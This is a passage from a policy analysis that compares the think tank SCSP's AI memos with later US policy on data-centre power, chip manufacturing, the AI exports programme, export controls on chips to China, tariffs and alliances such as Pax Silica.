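In two footnotes, SCSP credits the Biden administration with laying the groundwork for the idea and cites Biden's order on AI infrastructure, which offered federal sites to data-centre developers. Biden issued the order on 14 January 2025, two days before the memo's podcast episode. Trump's July order revoked it but kept the offer of federal land.

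AI companies had asked for much the same. The governance memo's figure of one to five gigawatts comes from a news report about OpenAI's pitch to Biden's White House, and the December energy paper cites OpenAI's infrastructure blueprint in support of new transmission lines. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobby group, backed many of the plan's provisions. A former president, the builders and their customers all favoured faster permits, so the administration did not need a think tank to suggest them.

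### Electricity demand and China's advantage

Both energy papers rely on a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' power demand would grow by 160% by 2030. SCSP gave no starting year, so the forecast is hard to check exactly.

The forecast of a 160% increase in data centres' electricity use by 2030 is holding up reasonably well. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). It expects them to use 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). That is growth of 106% in five years. It would be a 160% increase from about 385 TWh, a plausible level for a year or two before 2025. A McKinsey forecast cited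 by Utility Dive is higher, with demand rising from 60 gigawatts to between 170 and 220 by 2030, an increase of at least 180%.

SCSP's comparison with China is less useful. In its AGI memo, SCSP cited 8,950 TWh of electricity for China in 2022 and 4,439 TWh for the United States, and concluded that China had more capacity for sustained computing. The White House made a similar argument in the Action Plan, contrasting China's rapidly growing grid with American capacity that had "stagnated since the 1970s".

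But total generation is a poor measure of how much computing a country can do. All the world's data centres used only about 11% as much electricity in 2025 as the United States generated in 2022. A developer needs spare power at a particular site, soon, and chips to use it. China lacks the chips, as Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

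This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it fits the rest of SCSP's account, which gave the United States the edge in chips and data centres. The electricity gap is a poor measure of which country is ahead, but it is still a good argument for building power plants and lines in America, where delays in connecting to the grid hold projects back.

### Chips

The March 2025 microelectronics memo was about keeping the American lead in chips. SCSP's notes to the podcast episode *Microelectronics with Martijn Rasser and Brady Helwig* list its three aims: to make AI hardware far more energy-efficient, to create more opportunities for chip start-ups, and to protect against China's "predatory economic practices" and against security threats in chip design, manufacture and packaging.

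The first aim is directly relevant to the electricity problem. For decades a chip's power consumption fell as its components shrank, but this stopped in the mid-2000s. Helwig and a co-author argue in Rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* that new materials and designs could make AI more energy-efficient "by several orders of magnitude". Even a tenfold gain would ease the electricity problem more than any permit reform, although cheaper computing might lead people to use more of it. The Action Plan's chip section aims to restore manufacturing in the United States, which SCSP had meant its moonshots to complement. The plan contains no comparable programme for efficient hardware, so this aim counts as not adopted.

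SCSP wanted an "atoms-to-architectures pipeline" to help start-ups bring discoveries in materials and chip design to market, an idea from its 2023 chip plan. The think tank IFP had reached a similar view after dozens of interviews with founders and investors. It found that start-ups struggle to plan for real manufacturing while they develop their first products. It wanted the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body created under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, to focus on moonshots.

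On 19 August 2025 the centre's non-profit operator, Natcast, published *Alignment of the NSTC and White House AI and U.S. Semiconductor Priorities* (2025), arguing that its work closely fitted the Action Plan. Later that month the Department of Commerce called Natcast "unlawfully established" and handed the centre to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. The department promised reforms, but it is unclear whether start-ups have gained anything from them.

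The US government has partly adopted SCSP's recommendation to protect against Chinese practices. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative published a notice on its investigation into China's efforts to dominate the semiconductor industry. China had declined to hold consultations, according to USTR (2025). Biden's trade officials had opened the case a year earlier, before SCSP's memo, so Trump's were continuing existing work.

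The chip tariffs of January 2026 are a weaker match. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but exempted chips that help build up the American technology supply chain. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, so a tariff on their products does not protect them from Chinese competitors.

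## What did the memos recommend on competition with China abroad, and what followed?

SCSP wanted as many countries as possible to use American technology. It also wanted to keep the most important technology away from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it called the "Axis of Disruptors". Both aims recur across its memos on foreign policy, the techno-economic order, the Commerce Department and allies.

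Selling American AI technology abroad conflicts with keeping it from China. If Nvidia sells AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia, American exports grow, but the owner can rent the computing power to a company in China. Rules strict enough to stop this also burden honest customers, who may then buy from Huawei. SCSP proposed sorting countries by how far the United States could trust them, but did not say which countries belonged in which group.

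### The American "tech package"

The Digital Silk Road is China's effort to build networks, data centres and other digital infrastructure abroad. SCSP's foreign policy memo, *Reestablishing American Foreign Policy Power and Influence with Technology and Innovation*, attributed its success to the way Chinese companies sell complementary technologies as a package, with generous loans. Countries that buy the package then find it expensive to switch. By SCSP's figures, China built as much as 70% of Africa's broadband infrastructure. Huawei and ZTE raised their combined share of the world's telecoms equipment market from 37% in 2018 to 41% in 2023, despite an American campaign against them.

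SCSP wanted the United States to compete with China abroad by offering a "tech package" of internet connections, training and financing. The government would fund it through export credit, development finance, foreign aid and private investment. SCSP saw American companies as a stronger means of competing than the government. In 2022 those companies exported $626 billion of digital services, about nine times what the government spent on economic and military aid.

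The United States had no 5G hardware to sell, so SCSP's *The Future of the International Techno-Economic Order* treated cloud computing as the better prospect. It recommended diplomatic support, export financing and tax incentives for American cloud providers in markets where Chinese companies were competing. SCSP's *Modernizing the Department of Commerce for Strategic Competition* proposed doing this through a Tech Export Accelerator, a "one-stop shop" at the department's International Trade Administration that would connect companies with embassies and the federal financing agencies, and keep a database of possible deals.

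Trump's order of 23 July 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), applied the package idea to AI. Groups of companies would propose full-stack export packages, and the Commerce Department would choose the best with advice from other departments. The table compares SCSP's ideas with the order and the programme that followed. Some of the names use "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's term for AI since autumn 2026.

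| | SCSP's proposals | The order of July 2025 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Broadband, cloud services and training | Chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications | 33 approved packages |
| Federal help | Export credit, development finance, foreign aid and tax incentives | Loans, guarantees, equity, risk insurance and feasibility studies | Priority referrals for finance and faster export reviews |
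| Choice of markets | Places where Chinese companies compete | Each group of companies names its own | Diplomats offer a "menu" to foreign buyers |
| Coordination | A Tech Export Accelerator | An existing group of agencies under the secretary of state | A National SI Center at the Commerce Department |

The administration partly adopted both the tech package and the support for cloud exports. The order includes the bundling and most of the financing but no tax incentives, and it does little for countries that mainly need broadband. Foreign aid, which SCSP had counted on, shrank. The administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in July 2025 and moved its remaining work to the State Department. SCSP's December 2024 energy paper had also relied on USAID.

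The Accelerator counts as adopted. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes the centre as the "primary national gateway" for American AI exports, and the centre belongs to the agency SCSP had chosen. But much of the administrative structure predated the memos. The order has the Economic Diplomacy Action Group coordinate finance, and that group comes from a 2019 law and a memorandum that Biden signed in June 2024.

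### What the export programme delivered

The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* (2025). That was the last day the order allowed. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). A Commerce official said this was three times what the department had expected, IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that Commerce and State had too few staff for the work.

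On 16 November 2026 the department named its first 33 consortia. One of them is selling a Salesforce package that runs on the company's own cloud architecture and offers AI agents that use both its own and other companies' models (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

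This fits an objection Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had raised in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They feared the government would approve deals industry would pursue anyway, and wanted it to treat the programme as economic statecraft. SCSP should share this concern, since supporting a sale that would have happened anyway wins no business from Huawei. Companies prefer customers who can pay, but the tech package was meant largely for emerging markets, where China offers subsidised prices.

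Nearly sixteen months after the order, the programme had a list of approved sellers but had announced no sales through it. A second phase opened on 30 November, in which companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. This is probably more practical, as few buyers need everything at once, but it gives up the bundling that was supposed to match China's package deals.

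The large chip sales have come through agreements between governments instead. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal under which the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for American-run data centres there. Buyers must control physical and remote access and check who their customers are. The deal does what SCSP wanted for American cloud companies, although Qatar, one of the world's richest countries, had little need for a financing package.

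### Chokepoints and the AI Diffusion rule

To deny technology to rivals, SCSP proposed "Chokepoint Coalitions", small groups of countries that each control an essential step in making some technology. These would replace older export-control arrangements that have many members. SCSP also wanted a global licensing regime for the chips that train AI. Under it, adversaries would struggle to build the large clusters that frontier models and some weapons programmes need, while trustworthy countries would keep their access to the chips.

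As evidence for working with allies, SCSP said that joint controls with Japan and the Netherlands had helped cut the value of China's chip imports by more than 15%. This isn't very convincing, because Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking machines rather than chips, and chip sales fell worldwide in 2023. The better argument is that a control fails if another country sells the same thing.

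Biden's Commerce Department had released a licensing regime of this kind, the AI Diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, three days before the podcast episode on SCSP's memo. SCSP said in a footnote that the rule "aims to do this" and advised updating its thresholds regularly. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with broad exceptions for 18 close allies and partners. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, faced limits on how many chips they could buy. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect to be refused licences.

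The rule caused a backlash from allies and partners, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) noted. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it had never enforced and considered too burdensome for companies and insulting to the countries in the middle group. The withdrawal went against SCSP's recommendation. It also exposed a weakness in the strategy, because a global licensing system puts off some of the customers that the tech package is supposed to attract. Two months later Bajraktari praised the AI Action Plan's enforcement measures in his newsletter without mentioning the withdrawal.

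The memos' proposals for coalitions fared better. In AGORA's text of the Action Plan, the administration favours agreements among small groups of countries over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies" and proposes new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. It would press allies to follow American controls, if necessary with tariffs or rules that cover foreign goods made using American technology.

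Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing AI supply chains, comes closest to an actual coalition. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *美国务院：美国启动加快AI产品供应的计划* (2026), listed the group's members as Australia, Greece, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, is not listed. In August 2026 the State Department planned to spend $50 million on a system for verifying where AI-related goods come from, starting with Panama's ports. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes the aim as faster trade. Because this does more to ease trade among allies than to withhold goods from China, the Chokepoint Coalitions proposal has been only partly adopted.

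### Selling chips to China

Trump also relaxed the limits on direct sales to China. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. The administration agreed to grant licences in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD promised the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

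BIS put this policy into a rule on 13 January 2026. It had presumed it would refuse licences for chips like the H200, but would now consider applications case by case. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and a company could send China at most half as many of a given chip as it sold to American customers. The 25% chip tariff that Trump announced the next day was a way to collect the government's share as the chips passed through the country.

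The administration argued for selling Nvidia's chips to China on the grounds that Chinese developers who build on the company's chips and software will remain dependent on them. David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both made similar arguments. On this view, a ban gives Huawei the whole Chinese market and the profits to improve its chips, which it could then sell to the rest of the world. The argument applies to China the same reasoning SCSP had applied to other countries.

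Critics answered that because China is short of chips, Nvidia's chips add to its computing power instead of replacing Huawei's. The Chinese government also wants to be self-sufficient and has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products, so any dependence on Nvidia may end once Huawei catches up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had defended tight controls in an article that SCSP cites.

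The critics have the stronger argument for the next few years, at least while the shortage lasts. Their view is also closer to SCSP's, because rules meant to keep large clusters of chips out of China make little sense if Nvidia can sell China the chips directly. Here too, policy went against SCSP's recommendation.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the day it named the 33 export consortia, the Commerce Department also tightened its controls to address rented computing. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days to keep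 them. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they report what they are doing. The requirement covers Singapore even though it is a partner in Pax Silica.

In the same document, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion rule. The new controls bring back part of the licensing regime SCSP wanted, after the reversal of 2025. But they do not cover the whole world, and BIS can still approve applications to serve Chinese customers, which it will judge case by case.

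The rule's timing seems to have had little to do with think tanks. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Huang had already resigned, according to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026).

### Catching smugglers

SCSP said that BIS had outdated systems and too little money. It wanted AI agents, supervised by experts, to search export data, shipping records and intelligence reports for violations as they happened. A new intelligence unit at the Commerce Department would share this work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

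The Action Plan partly adopts these proposals. It calls for joint work with intelligence officials to find out where chips are being diverted, and for more checks on buyers in high-risk countries. However, its main technical idea is a different one, to explore chip features that can confirm which country a chip is in. Location checks would catch smuggled chips that shipping records miss, but they would not help when a Chinese company rents a chip that stays in Malaysia.

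Evidence of that kind is more likely to be in contracts and emails, which is a good reason to pay informants. SCSP wanted a whistleblower programme like the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which protects people who report violations and gives some of them a share of the penalties. It suggested that a non-profit or a public-private partnership could run it. That would avoid creating a new office, but an outside body couldn't protect employees from retaliation without legislation.

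In 2025 senators introduced bills on both subjects. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would have BIS pay whistleblowers, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips. Neither had become law by the end of that year.

### Tariffs and the World Trade Organization

SCSP's motto for trade was "free trade for free nations; managed trade for autocracies". It recommended tariffs under Section 301, which lets the government respond to particular unfair practices after an investigation. Chinese companies in critical industries would have to show that they received no subsidies before selling in the United States. SCSP warned against sweeping tariffs on consumer goods because they could raise inflation.

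In April 2025 Trump did the opposite of what SCSP had recommended and announced a tariff of at least 10% on imports from nearly every country. Even after negotiations, Japan and the European Union faced 15% on most goods. Trump's officials did, however, continue a Section 301 case on Chinese chips. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the new tariffs did not authorise them. SCSP's narrower approach would have been legally safer.

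The tariffs also made the rest of SCSP's strategy harder to carry out, because a government that has just lost sales in America has less reason to give up sales in China at Washington's request. SCSP itself was sometimes tough on allies, and wanted "clear reciprocal consequences" for those that single out American technology companies with taxes or regulation.

SCSP titled its section on the World Trade Organization (WTO) "Rip and Replace the Failed WTO", but it only asked the government to consider a more flexible approach. The government would manage trade with adversaries through tariffs and quotas and make deeper agreements with trusted partners on AI, chips and energy. Trump partly adopted this approach in 2025. He kept the United States in the WTO and did not build a replacement, but he set tariff rates country by country, which goes against the WTO's basic rule of equal treatment.

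### Allies, diplomats and talks with China

SCSP's memo on allies, *Organizing the World for American Prosperity*, proposes basing a country's place on its technical ability, resources, values and security. The most capable and secure partners would develop sensitive technology together in an arrangement modeled on the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan could contribute idle nuclear power, and Canada could contribute hydropower.

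Countries with weaker security would get "AGI for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. They would receive safeguarded models, or applications that don't reveal the model's weights, for uses such as medicine and farming. In return, they might help stop dangerous AI from spreading. Atoms for Peace is a less reassuring precedent than SCSP implies, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States.

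The tiers have been adopted only in part, if at all. Pax Silica has a single list of members, and the Action Plan offers the full technology stack to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", if the deals meet American security requirements. The plan also encourages open-weight models, which are available to countries in every tier. SCSP wanted an allies-only bank to finance digital infrastructure, but neither the plan nor the export order includes anything equivalent.

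SCSP proposed an under secretary of state for technology, who would have overseen technology trade, export controls and digital policy alongside a presidential envoy for technology competition. Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged and closed many offices in his 2025 reorganization but did not create the post. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica that December.

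None of the four memos proposes talks with China about AI. SCSP wanted "maximum pressure" and reserved cooperation for allies. Trump has combined competition with diplomacy. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). An incident channel could help even a government that follows SCSP's advice, because a country preparing to disrupt its rival's AI systems needs a way to explain that an accident was not an attack.
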